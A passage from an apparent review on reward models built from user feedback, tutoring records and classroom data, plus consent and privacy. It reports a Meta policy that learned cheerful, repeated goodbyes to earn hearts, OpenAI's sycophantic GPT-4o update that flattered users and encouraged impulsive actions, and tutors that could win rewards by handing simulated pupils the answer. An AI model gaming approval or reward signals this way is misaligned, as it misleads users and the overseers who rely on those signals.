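In the instructions printed in an appendix, the researchers first tell gpt-oss-120b to use only strong evidence from the user's latest message. But when the message is unclear, they let it judge the response for itself. It can then label the case as positive engagement if it thinks the response is good, or as a rejection if it thinks the response is poor. A user might write "Okay, next question", and the training data would record gpt-oss-120b's opinion of the previous answer as if it were the user's. This contradicts the main text, which describes unclear messages as neutral by default.

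Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels came from this rule, but their other figures suggest it was a lot. In the sample of 10,000, there was one positive message for every 17 negative ones, so about 6% of the messages with an opinion were positive. If step 2 added 12,310 positive cases and this was an increase of 29%, there were already about 42,000, or roughly 24% of the training data before step 2. The rule for unclear messages is the most likely reason the share of positive cases rose from 6% to 24%.

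The refusal corrections also replace users' opinions with gpt-oss-120b's. This is sensible when a user is angry about being refused help with a crime, but it means the model's accuracy on refusals doesn't come from user feedback.

In another test, on 948 held-out cases from WildChat, WildReward predicted users' reactions much better than conventional reward models did. But the labels came from the same process, so WildReward may have done well partly by imitating gpt-oss-120b. Two of the researchers also checked the negative cases and removed any complaint that either of them attributed to personal preference, so the test provides little evidence about whether WildReward captures users' tastes.

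*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) claims that users notice things language models miss. If so, labels based on a language model's opinion leave out the information that makes user data worth collecting. Researchers could test this by having gpt-oss-120b rate the same responses with the users' follow-ups hidden, then training a second reward model on those ratings. If the second model did as well as WildReward, the follow-ups would have contributed little.

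### Selection bias

Even accurate labels describe only the answers that users react to. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 good answers and 1,000 bad ones, and users comment on 2% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. The developer gets comments on 20 good answers and 200 bad ones, so only about 9% of the answers with comments are good, although half of all the answers are. This is selection bias, in which the cases that enter a dataset differ systematically from those that don't.

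A developer who knows how often users comment on good and bad answers can correct for the difference by weighting each commented answer by 1 divided by its comment rate. With rates of 2% for good answers and 20% for bad ones, each good answer with a comment counts 50 times and each bad one counts 5 times. The 20 good answers and 200 bad ones then each have a total weight of 1,000, which restores the original balance.

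The correction depends on the rates being accurate. If the developer thinks users comment on 4% of good answers when the true rate is 2%, the weight is 25 instead of 50, and good answers seem to make up a third of the total. Large weights also magnify random variation. Users might easily comment on 15 or 25 of the good answers instead of 20, which a weight of 50 would turn into 750 or 1,250. And if only programmers comment on good answers, the weighted data will contain the right number of good answers, but they will all be about programming.

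To estimate the rates, a developer could ask annotators to label a random sample of all responses, including those without comments. This costs much less than labelling every response.

### Estimating unknown rates

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the rates from the feedback itself. Their main example is copying. People often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoy it. A response that nobody copied may therefore still be good, and how likely that is depends on the type of conversation.

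Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a copy requires two things: the user likes the response, and the user is in a situation where they would copy a response they liked. This gives four groups:

- The user likes the response and would copy it. This is the only group that produces a copy.
- The user dislikes the response, but would have copied a better one.
- The user likes the response, but wouldn't copy anything in this situation.
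- The user dislikes the response and wouldn't have copied anything anyway.

One part of the model estimates the chance that the user likes the response, and another estimates the chance that they would copy a response they liked. Suppose these estimates are 60% and 30% for a piece of small talk. The chance that the user doesn't copy it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82, and the chance that they like it but don't copy it is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the user doesn't copy it, the probability that the response was good is 0.42 / 0.82, or about 51%. Training then counts the response as 51% good and 49% bad, whereas a simpler method would count it as entirely bad. For a factual answer with the same 60% chance of being liked but a 90% chance of being copied if liked, the probability is 13%, so not copying is much stronger evidence that the response was bad. The method repeats these calculations throughout training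 as the two estimates change.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that this removes the bias on average, provided that the estimated probabilities of the four groups are correct. These probabilities are hard to estimate because the data show only how often people copy. If users copy 10% of a certain type of response, they might like all of them and copy one in ten, or like a fifth of them and copy half of those. Both fit the data equally well. The training formulas also treat the estimates of how often users like responses and how often they copy the ones they like identically, so swapping the two would change nothing. Identifying which estimate measures quality requires other evidence, such as ratings for a random sample or an experiment that makes copying easier for some users.

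In the researchers' tests on the HelpSteer dataset, ImplicitRM's scores explained 31% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 28% for the best alternative and 12% for treating every uncopied response as bad. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the figures were 52%, 48% and 15%.

However, the researchers simulated the feedback. They took datasets that already had ratings, split the responses into good and bad, and hid some of the good labels at random. Every good response in a dataset therefore had the same chance of being marked as copied, whether it answered a factual question or made small talk. The tests show that the method can work when some praise is missing, but they leave out the differences between conversations that it was designed to handle. The method still needs to be tested on real copying data, with independent ratings of the responses that nobody copied.

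### Learning from what users ask for

WildReward reduces each message to a number from 1 to 4. If a user writes "shorter, please", the number reflects their dissatisfaction but not their request for a shorter answer. Jin and colleagues try to use the content of the message too, in an approach they call reinforcement learning from human interaction.

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the messages in WildChat. Excluding opening requests, 55% of messages were new requests, 36% repeated a request with some feedback, 7% repeated it without feedback and 2% were praise. Peng and colleagues found an opinion in only 18% of follow-ups from the same source. The difference probably comes from the definitions. For example, Jin and colleagues count it as feedback when a user asks what hoods signify in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see them. Their instructions to GPT-4o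 also contain only the user's two requests, without the reply in between, so it couldn't check whether the second request was a complaint about the reply.

In the first method, a language model rewrites its reply in light of the user's next message. The rewrite and the original form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the chosen response. The second method works without a follow-up message. A language model summarises what a user seems to like, based on their past conversations, and an existing reward model uses the summary to score 64 possible replies. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form a pair. Both methods then train the policy on these pairs with DPO.

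The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 model to compare new replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 32.5% of these comparisons. After training on the user-guided rewrites, it won 52.0%. But a control version, trained on replies rewritten without the user's feedback, won 46.3%. About 14 points of the 19.5-point gain therefore came from rewriting in general, and about 6 from the feedback. In a study with ten participants, people preferred the policy trained on user-guided rewrites to the starting policy 73% of the time, but this study didn't include the control.

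The rewrites also needed heavy filtering. When the researchers discarded poor examples using an existing reward model and other checks, the gain on their user-based tests was 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 points without filtering. As with WildReward, much of the benefit seems to depend on using another model to assess quality.

The users' feedback is also about replies that are no longer in the data. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies. For example, one user complained that an essay was shorter than the 2,000 words they had asked for, but Llama's essay may have been long enough. A developer with its own chatbot could avoid this problem by keeping the replies that users saw.

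Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also found mixed results from using the content of feedback. Using this content improved performance on MTBench, a set of short, human-written test questions, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

### When user approval misleads training

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a policy is rewarded for approval. Their reward model predicts the chance that a response will get a heart. It predicted approval well across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, where its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

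They then trained three versions of a policy that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts: 0, 0.1 or 0.3, on top of fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, which assigns users to different versions at random, each version answered at least a million prompts. Users gave hearts 9.7% more often with a weight of 0.1, and 28% more often with 0.3, than with a weight of 0. Only about one response in a thousand gets a heart, so these are increases from 1,000 hearts per million responses to roughly 1,100 and 1,280. The result for 0.1 is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent even though one user can write many of them.

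Meanwhile, scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%. The policy became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the version with the large weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. The policy learned to say goodbye from the training data, where users liked a warm goodbye at the end of a good conversation and responses with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart.

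OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

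The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. The case is therefore weaker evidence about thumbs clicks than Meta's experiment is about hearts, because Meta changed only one weight.

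OpenAI released the update because it did well on standard tests and the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users. The user trial had little chance of catching the sycophancy, because it relied on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded.

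OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may be difficult with a reward model. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, are much harder than hearts to predict from individual responses.

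## Using tutoring sessions and classroom records

User approval is an especially poor guide in teaching, because pupils often just want to finish their homework. In a university course on AI described in *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025), about a quarter of the messages students sent to a chatbot were requests to write, convert or summarise something.

The pupil who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 would probably like the bare answer, 5/6, while an expert teacher would probably approve of the tutor's question. But a different reply could teach more than either. A pupil who has never seen a common denominator might learn more from a worked example, such as 1/2 + 1/4, than from a question they can't answer.

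Google found a difference of this kind when it evaluated LearnLM, a version of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model trained for tutoring. According to *LearnLM* (2024), experienced tutors played learners in conversations with LearnLM and other models, and a separate group of experts read the transcripts. The readers preferred LearnLM to the original Gemini 1.5 Pro and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the role-players had no substantial preference. One role-player complained that LearnLM held back answers even when the student clearly needed them. Real pupils' preferences may differ from teachers' even more, since the role-players had teaching experience themselves.

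Experts also disagree with each other. For *Teaching Spell Checkers to Teach* (2025), ten experts rated a system that responds to spelling mistakes. All ten gave its reasoning about the mistake the same rating in 74.7% of cases, but they all agreed on the rating for its choice of teaching action in only 26.7%. According to the paper, they agreed less about the action because there are several good ways to teach the same thing. That is plausible, but the ratings for reasoning were also so close to the maximum that they left little room for disagreement.

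### What the collections contain

Bridge, the source of the expert and novice replies in MathTutorBench, is a collection of 700 snippets from real online maths tutoring. Before revising a novice's reply, the experts identified the type of mistake the pupil had made and chose a strategy. But they wrote their versions after the sessions, so the data can't show how the pupils would have responded to them.

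In MathDial, human teachers tutor language models that play pupils with plausible misconceptions. Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam (2026) used a similar method for Earth science in *ConvoLearn*. They also trained a classifier on their dialogues and compared its scores with experts' ratings of real classrooms. The correlations were between 0.118 and 0.258, so the scores explained only about 1% to 7% of the variation in the ratings.

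The NCTE transcripts record real maths lessons in elementary schools, but Macina and colleagues left them out of MathTutorBench because they have many speakers. A teacher may answer one pupil for the benefit of the others, and the next person to speak may be someone else. A developer splitting a lesson into prompts and responses would have to work out whom each remark was for. The best reply for the class also may not be the best one for the pupil who asked.

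Researchers have since described larger collections of real tutoring. In *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)*, Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) present 4,654 maths transcripts from UPchieve, a US non-profit that tutors low-income pupils online. They call it the largest public collection of tutoring interactions. It covers more than 4,000 hours. This first version contains only text, although the sessions could also include a whiteboard and voice chat. A tutor who writes "look at this side" may be pointing at a drawing that readers of the transcript can't see.

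The law on pupils' records limits what platforms can share, and removing personal details is harder in maths than in most subjects. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* that general-purpose privacy tools mistake numbers for dates or identifiers and delete the maths.

Two other datasets come closer to measuring learning because they combine tutoring dialogues with pupils' answers to practice questions. *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) uses data from 588 pupils on Eedi, a maths platform with human tutors, and 136 pupils on Khan Academy, where the tutor was an AI model. The data include about 259 answers per pupil on Eedi and 416 on Khan Academy, so a researcher can see how pupils answered questions after a conversation. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) uses 1,911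 dialogues from a public Eedi set.

| Collection | Tutor | Learner | Size | Evidence of quality or learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Novices, revised by experts | Real pupils | 700 snippets | Experts' revisions |
| MathDial | Human teachers | Simulated pupils | 2,861 dialogues | Labels for the teacher's strategy |
| ConvoLearn | Human teachers | Simulated pupils | 2,134 dialogues | Labels for six aspects of teaching |
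| Million Tutoring Moves | Human tutors | Real pupils | 4,654 transcripts | None described |
| Eedi | Human tutors | Real pupils | 1,775 dialogues | 152,280 answers to questions |
| Khan Academy | AI tutor | Real pupils | 1,800 dialogues | 56,529 answers to questions |

Even real dialogues may reveal little about what a pupil is thinking. In the tutoring data used for *Who Am I?* (2026), pupils wrote an average of 4.35 words per turn. A pupil who replies "ok" may have understood the explanation or may just want to move on.

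### MRBench's eight criteria

MRBench contains 192 dialogues from Bridge and MathDial, each with eight or nine possible replies, some from people and some from language models. Annotators marked every reply on eight criteria. Macina and colleagues turned these marks into preference pairs by counting how many criteria each reply met and labelling the reply with the higher count as better.

A simple count often produces ties and gives a friendly tone the same weight as useful guidance. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, therefore weighted the criteria differently. In one of their examples, a pupil calculates 6 × 9 + 2 as 99. One reply reminds the pupil to multiply before adding, and the other asks, "What was your first step?" The table shows the points for each reply.

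| Criterion | Maximum | Reminder | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies that there is a mistake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Locates the mistake | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gives relevant guidance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Makes clear what to do next | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sounds human | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Is coherent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Has an encouraging tone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
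| Total | 4.55 | 4.55 | 3.30 |

The reminder gets full marks, but the human annotators preferred the question, with good reason. Adding before multiplying would give 6 × 11 = 66, not 99, so the reminder may address a mistake the pupil didn't make. Asking about the first step would help the tutor find out what the pupil did.

Four annotators compared pairs of replies for this study. On the pairs that all four judged, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.72, much higher than in most of the preference data discussed earlier. They agreed on an order of priorities, with factual accuracy first, and decided that a tutor should give the solution if hints have already failed. However, their agreement may partly reflect their similar backgrounds. All four had degrees in computer science or language processing, and the paper doesn't describe them as teachers.

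### How well reward models judge tutoring

The reward model in MathTutorBench was trained on about 8,100 preference pairs from MRBench and MathDial. For the MathDial pairs, Macina and colleagues used labels for the teacher's strategy, ranking a reply that probed the pupil's understanding above one that contained part of the solution. Accuracy was 80% with MRBench pairs alone, 77% with MathDial pairs alone, and 84% with both. Training on 22,000 pairs from artificial dialogues built from worked solutions gave only 60%.

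These figures come from the test described earlier, which uses Bridge's expert and novice replies. The researchers kept those replies out of the training data. Judge models scored below 70% on the test, even when the prompt listed the teaching criteria.

But the Bridge test is fairly easy. Petukhova and Kochmar note that the novices often wrote generic replies such as "try again", which a reward model can reject without identifying the pupil's mistake. On 414 pairs labelled with their own annotators' preferences, the MathTutorBench reward model was 69% accurate. Some of this material may have been in its training data, so even 69% could be too high.

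For *PEARL*, a system for training AI tutors, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two experienced teachers compare 300 pairs of complete tutoring dialogues. The MathTutorBench reward model agreed with the teachers on 50.7% of the pairs, about the same as guessing. The test is partly unfair because Macina and colleagues designed the model to score a tutor's next reply, not a whole conversation. Still, a developer who relied on the 84% figure could greatly overestimate how well the model would do on a different tutoring task.

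Petukhova and Kochmar also trained their own reward models. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite MRBench replies to make one aspect better or worse, such as how well the reply locates the mistake, and added the resulting pairs to their weighted MRBench data. Their best model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 74% on the 414 pairs, compared with 64% for an 8-billion-parameter general-purpose model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

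The 74% accuracy is probably somewhat too high. The researchers tried several combinations of training data and reported the best results on the same test pairs, with accuracies ranging from 67% to 74%. With 414 pairs, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and picking the best of several results favours lucky ones. The data that raised the smallest model's accuracy from 68% to 74% raised that of two larger models only from 69% to 70%. Repeating the comparison on new dialogues, with teachers as annotators, would show how much of the gain is real.

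Labels from language models are cheaper, but can make the results circular. *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared replies from GPT-4 and a smaller tutor, and labelled GPT-4's reply as better whenever the two assessed the pupil differently or chose different actions. Training a Llama model on these pairs with DPO raised its accuracy from 64% to 77%, but accuracy here meant matching GPT-4's assessments and actions.

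The same caution applies to *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026), which trained reward models to score educational texts for qualities such as structure and engagement. The best model matched GPT-4.1-mini's judgments in 91.7% of comparisons. The researchers would need comparisons by teachers to test whether it matches teachers' views.

For LearnLM, Google started each conversation with instructions to the tutor, such as "do not reveal the answer", and raters judged how closely each reply followed them. Google trained a reward model on these judgements and used it for RLHF. It chose this approach because, according to *LearnLM*, good tutoring varies too much between ages, subjects and cultures for a single definition, so the teacher or developer should define it.

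This reduces disagreement about taste, because the instructions specify whether raters should favour the question about fractions or the bare answer. But the labels measure whether a reply follows the instructions, so a reply can score highly for carrying out a bad teaching plan.

### Solving problems and teaching them

Macina and colleagues also used their reward model to compare language models with human teachers. They calculated each model's win rate, the percentage of cases in which the reward model scored the language model's reply above the teacher's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model built for maths, solved 88% of the problems but had a win rate of only 6%.

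The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between subject knowledge and teaching. One of the eight models they tested was good at maths and bad at tutoring, but the evidence for a trade-off depends heavily on that model. Among the other seven, better problem-solvers didn't generally have lower win rates. LearnLM-1.5-Pro solved the most problems, 94%, and tied for the highest win rate, 64%.

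The win rates also depend on the criteria for good teaching used to train the reward model. GPT-4o's win rate rose from 50% to 82% when the researchers added a prompt with instructions to do things such as nudge the student and ask guiding questions. These instructions are close to the training criteria, so GPT-4o may have become a better tutor, or just better at displaying the features that the reward model scores highly.

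All of these language models date from 2024. Chang and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, though newer models have since replaced these too. In their tests, each model tutored simulated pupils, and Gemini-3.1-Pro graded the full dialogues on a rubric with eight parts:

- accuracy
- not giving answers away too early
- completing the lesson
- keeping the amount of information manageable
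- guiding the pupil with questions
- encouraging the pupil to reflect on their reasoning
- adapting to the pupil
- emotional support

GPT-5.1 scored 94.1 out of 100 for accuracy but only 51.6 for not giving answers away. Gemini-3-Flash scored 97.1 and 80.4 on the same measures. Knowing the answer and holding it back still seem to be separate skills, but the gap between the two scores is much smaller for Gemini-3-Flash.

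Chang and colleagues trained a reward model, PEARL-RM, on 803,000 annotations from Gemini-3-Pro, then used it to train a tutor. PEARL-RM agreed with the two teachers on 82.0% of the 300 dialogue pairs. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, agreed on 78.3%, a difference of only 11 pairs. Both agreed with the teachers much more often on pairs with a large quality gap, as measured by Gemini-3.1-Pro. PEARL-RM agreed on 94.3% of those pairs and 69.3% of the closest ones.

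A detailed rubric doesn't guarantee consistent scores. For not giving answers away, PEARL-RM gave GPT-5.1 84.9, while Gemini-3.1-Pro gave it 51.6. PEARL-RM also rated the new tutor slightly above GPT-5.1 overall, by 92.9 to 91.8, but in blind comparisons teachers preferred GPT-5.1's dialogues 52% of the time and the new tutor's 38%, with the rest tied. Because the new tutor was trained to get high scores from PEARL-RM, those scores are less trustworthy than the teachers' judgments.

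The teachers preferred the new tutor to the model it was built from, by 64% to 31%, so the training seems to have improved its dialogues by their standards. However, the pupils were all simulated, so nobody could check whether the dialogues led to any learning.

### Rewarding tutors for pupils' later answers

*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos and Baraniuk, 2025) tries to reward the result of tutoring directly. It uses a language model to predict whether a pupil would answer correctly after each possible tutor reply, then combines this prediction with GPT-4o's marks on a teaching rubric to form preference pairs for DPO. The trained tutor's replies led to a higher predicted chance of a correct answer, but researchers would need to try the replies on pupils to confirm the improvement.

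*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) rewards the tutor after the dialogue ends. A simulated pupil attempts the original problem several times, and the reward is the share of correct attempts. The problem has a known answer, so a program can check the attempts.

The tutor can get a high reward without teaching, by telling the simulated pupil the answer. If the tutor writes "5/6", the pupil can copy it and be right every time. The method therefore adds a second reward from several judge models, which assess how well the tutor taught. In the strictest version, the tutor gets a fixed penalty if the judges don't accept the dialogue, whatever the pupil's result. Using judges brings back the reliance on opinions about good teaching that rewarding the pupil's result was supposed to avoid. Testing the pupil on a different problem, such as 1/4 + 1/5, would make copying useless,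 but a simulated pupil may already know how to solve it.

Simulated pupils may also behave differently from real ones. *StudentSim* (2026) warns that a reward based on a prompted language model is only as good as the model's ability to stay in character. Chang and colleagues' simulated pupils gave a wrong answer in 4.5% of their turns and a partly correct one in 25.3%. In the data for *Who Am I?*, GPT-4.1 marked 43% of pupils' answers to their tutors' questions as incorrect. The figures aren't directly comparable because the problems and marking schemes were different, but the simulated pupils' error rate would be only 31% of attempts even if every partly correct answer counted as wrong.

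*StudentSim* trains its simulated pupils on records of real pupils' behaviour instead. Experts rated the resulting tutor as more accurate and more personalised than one trained with a prompted simulation. This suggests that realistic simulated pupils produce better rewards, but the evidence again comes from experts' ratings.

### Learning gains as a test

A learning gain is an improvement in what pupils can do without help, and researchers have measured it in trials with real pupils. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey, describes a five-month high school trial that combined an AI tutor with reinforcement learning to choose each pupil's practice problems. Pupils whose practice adapted to their progress did better in an unassisted final exam than those who followed a fixed order. The trial supports adapting the order of practice problems, but it didn't compare different ways of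 replying to a mistake.

Trials of AI tutors have had mixed results. *LearnLM* cites two 2024 papers, *AI tutoring outperforms active learning* by Kestin and colleagues and *Generative AI can harm learning* by Bastani and colleagues. An evaluator therefore can't assume that pupils learn from using an AI tutor, or that those who use one more will learn more.

A pupil's next answer arrives within a minute, but it may only show that they followed the last hint. A test a week later is better evidence, and an exam at the end of term is better still, but the longer the wait, the more other replies and lessons affect the result. The survey describes this as a trade-off between frequent rewards, which a tutor can learn from but also exploit, and delayed outcomes, which reflect learning more directly but are noisier. In *Million Tutoring Moves*, half of the sessions have 22 or more messages from the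 tutor, and one test result after such a session can't show which message helped.

**Confounding.** In ordinary tutoring records, the type of reply depends on the pupil. Suppose tutors ask questions when pupils nearly understand and give the answer when pupils are lost. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second would pass next week's test whatever the tutor said, questions will wrongly appear far more effective than answers. The Eedi and Khan Academy records have a similar problem because pupils choose when to ask for help. They probably ask when they are stuck, so topics with a tutoring conversation may have worse results than topics without one, even if the tutoring helps.

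Researchers can adjust for pupils' earlier answers, which these records include, but not for anything unrecorded, such as tiredness or help from a parent. Random assignment solves this problem because it makes the groups similar on average in every other respect.

**Sample size.** Suppose that half of the pupils who get the bare answer can solve 1/4 + 1/5 a week later. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, using the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many pupils in each group:

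n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of pupils in the two groups who solve the sum.

| Solve the sum after the bare answer | Solve the sum after the question | Pupils needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 52% | 9,800 |

A single reply probably has a small effect, so the last row may be the most realistic. By this formula, a trial that split the 588 Eedi pupils into two equal groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 percentage points or more. With the 136 Khan Academy pupils, the difference would have to be about 24 points. A longer test or an adjustment for earlier results would reduce the number of pupils needed, because both remove some of the random variation.

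A trial that assigns whole classes instead of individual pupils needs more pupils, because those in the same class share a teacher and tend to get similar results. With classes of 25 and 15% of the variation between classes, it needs 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6 times as many. For the 5-point improvement, that means about 7,200 pupils, or almost 290 classes, in each group. An online platform can avoid this by assigning pupils individually.

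These numbers make learning gains impractical as labels for thousands of preference pairs. A more basic obstacle is that a pupil who makes a mistake can receive only one of the two replies first. A trial can show which type of reply works better on average, but not which one would have been better for a particular pupil.

Learning gains are more useful for checking a finished reward model. A platform could have a language model write eight replies to each mistake, then show some pupils the reply the reward model scored highest and others one of the eight at random. A week later, both groups would take the same test of new problems without help. If a large trial found no meaningful difference, the reward model's scores would be a poor guide to learning, however often they matched teachers' preferences. Choosing all of a pupil's replies the same way for several weeks would produce a larger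 effect than changing a single reply, so the trial would need fewer pupils.

The researchers would also have to test the pupils who stopped using the tutor. If struggling pupils give up when the tutor keeps asking questions, those who remain will do well in the test, and testing only them will make the questions seem more effective than they were.

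## Obtaining consent and protecting the people in the data

To follow pupils from a tutoring session to a test a week later, researchers have to store what each pupil wrote and got wrong. Chat logs contain similar details about adults. Before using such records, a developer needs to know what people agreed to, who else the text mentions, and whether any of these people are children. It then has to decide what to remove, who can read the rest, and what to do if someone withdraws consent.

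### What people agreed to

Training and evaluation carry different risks, so permission for one doesn't cover the other. A policy or generative reward model may later reproduce parts of its training conversations, and developers can't easily remove a single conversation from a trained model. A scalar reward model is much less likely to reveal text because it outputs only numbers. An evaluator can delete a test conversation at any time, but researchers often publish test sets so others can check their results, and anyone who downloads them can read the text. A consent form should therefore ask separately about training, evaluation and publication.

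Companies' privacy policies are usually vaguer. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot about using interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Anthropic asked users to opt in until September 2025, when it began using their chats unless they opted out.

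OpenAI and Microsoft offered a way to opt out, but Meta had no clear one. King and colleagues contradict themselves about Google, listing a clear opt-out in their table but not in their text. The companies generally excluded business customers' data by default.

The policies may have changed again since these findings, so a developer needs to check the current ones. A developer with old chats also needs to know which policy and settings applied when each conversation took place. For example, someone who chatted with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in early 2025 without opting in did not agree to have those chats used for training.

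Leaving a default setting unchanged is weak evidence of agreement. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, had ten computing students do everyday tasks in a simulated version of ChatGPT. In one session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain personal details, with a shortcut to the setting that stops OpenAI training on chats. The panel made students more aware of the setting and more likely to use it. The study is too small to estimate how many users would opt out, but it suggests that some people keep the default because they don't know they can change it. (Those who opt out may also have different preferences from those who stay.)

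### Conditions that make sharing more acceptable

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate how sensitive various kinds of personal information are. Of these users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered chats more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls and text messages. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness.

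Each user also read 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate the sharing was. The scenarios varied the recipient, purpose, location and type of conversation, and three protections: whether the user was asked or told about the data collection, whether the conversations were anonymised, and whether identifying details were removed.

Only the protections made a detectable difference to how appropriate users found the sharing, and the effects were small. Even with all three in place, the estimated average rating was 41 out of 100, below the midpoint of the scale. Not telling the user lowered it by 4 points, leaving identifying details in by 2 and not anonymising by 1, so without any protection it would be about 34. Users rated sharing with university researchers no better than sharing with big technology companies, and sharing for research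 on the risks of AI no better than sharing for advertising.

Tran and colleagues emphasise asking for consent in advance, but their estimates for asking users and merely informing them differ by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The scenarios also mention only that someone asked the user, not that the user agreed. The survey therefore doesn't measure how people feel about uses they have agreed to.

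### WildChat's two agreements

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the source of WildReward's training data, asked for consent more openly than most companies do. Its public website offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without an account. Visitors first had to accept terms that covered the collection, sharing and retention of their data and allowed its use for research, service improvement and product development. A second window asked them to confirm: "I agree that my data may be published or shared."

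Everyone had to see both screens to use the chatbot. But Zhao and colleagues' summary of the terms lists only broad categories of permitted use and doesn't mention training or evaluating a model. The researchers trained a language model on the data and set aside 14,743 conversations for the WildBench test. Someone who clicked through the screens to ask about a rash may not have expected either use.

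Free access may also have pressured people to agree. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some WildChat users may have had low incomes or lived in countries that ban ChatGPT. These users would have had few alternatives, and those in countries with bans could face serious consequences if someone identified them. Zhao and colleagues describe no age check and no procedure for withdrawing.

A user who shares a chat publicly has agreed to even less. *ShareChat* (2025) gathers more than 140,000 conversations that users had shared publicly, and some of those users may have wanted only to show a friend a funny answer.

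### People who didn't take part

Users can consent only for themselves, but their conversations often include information about other people. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) describes WildChat conversations about people who had no chance to refuse. In one, a professor asked for help with a recommendation letter and gave details of a student's courses and marks. In another, a user pasted in a business message about a named person's price negotiations.

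In tutoring records, pupils may mention siblings or classmates, and human tutors are also part of the data. Consent is even harder to handle for recordings of whole lessons, because if one family refuses, the researcher has to cut that pupil's remarks, and the teacher's next reply may no longer make sense.

The safest course is to leave out requests that usually involve other people's information, such as reference letters and pasted emails. This would make the data less representative of what users ask for, so a developer may prefer to have someone rewrite these conversations with invented details. The rewriter should check that the preferred response is still better, since changing a detail can change which answer is right.

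### Children and schools

The six companies in King and colleagues' analysis had different policies on children. Anthropic didn't allow users under 18, though it didn't verify ages. Microsoft let teenagers use its chatbot but didn't train on chats from signed-in users under 18. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. The researchers infer that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably trained on teenagers' chats by default, because they found no separate rule for teenagers.

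The main privacy law for American schools is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which covers schools and universities that receive federal education funding. A school generally needs a parent's signed and dated consent before disclosing identifiable information from a pupil's records. The consent must specify which records will be disclosed, for what purpose and to whom.

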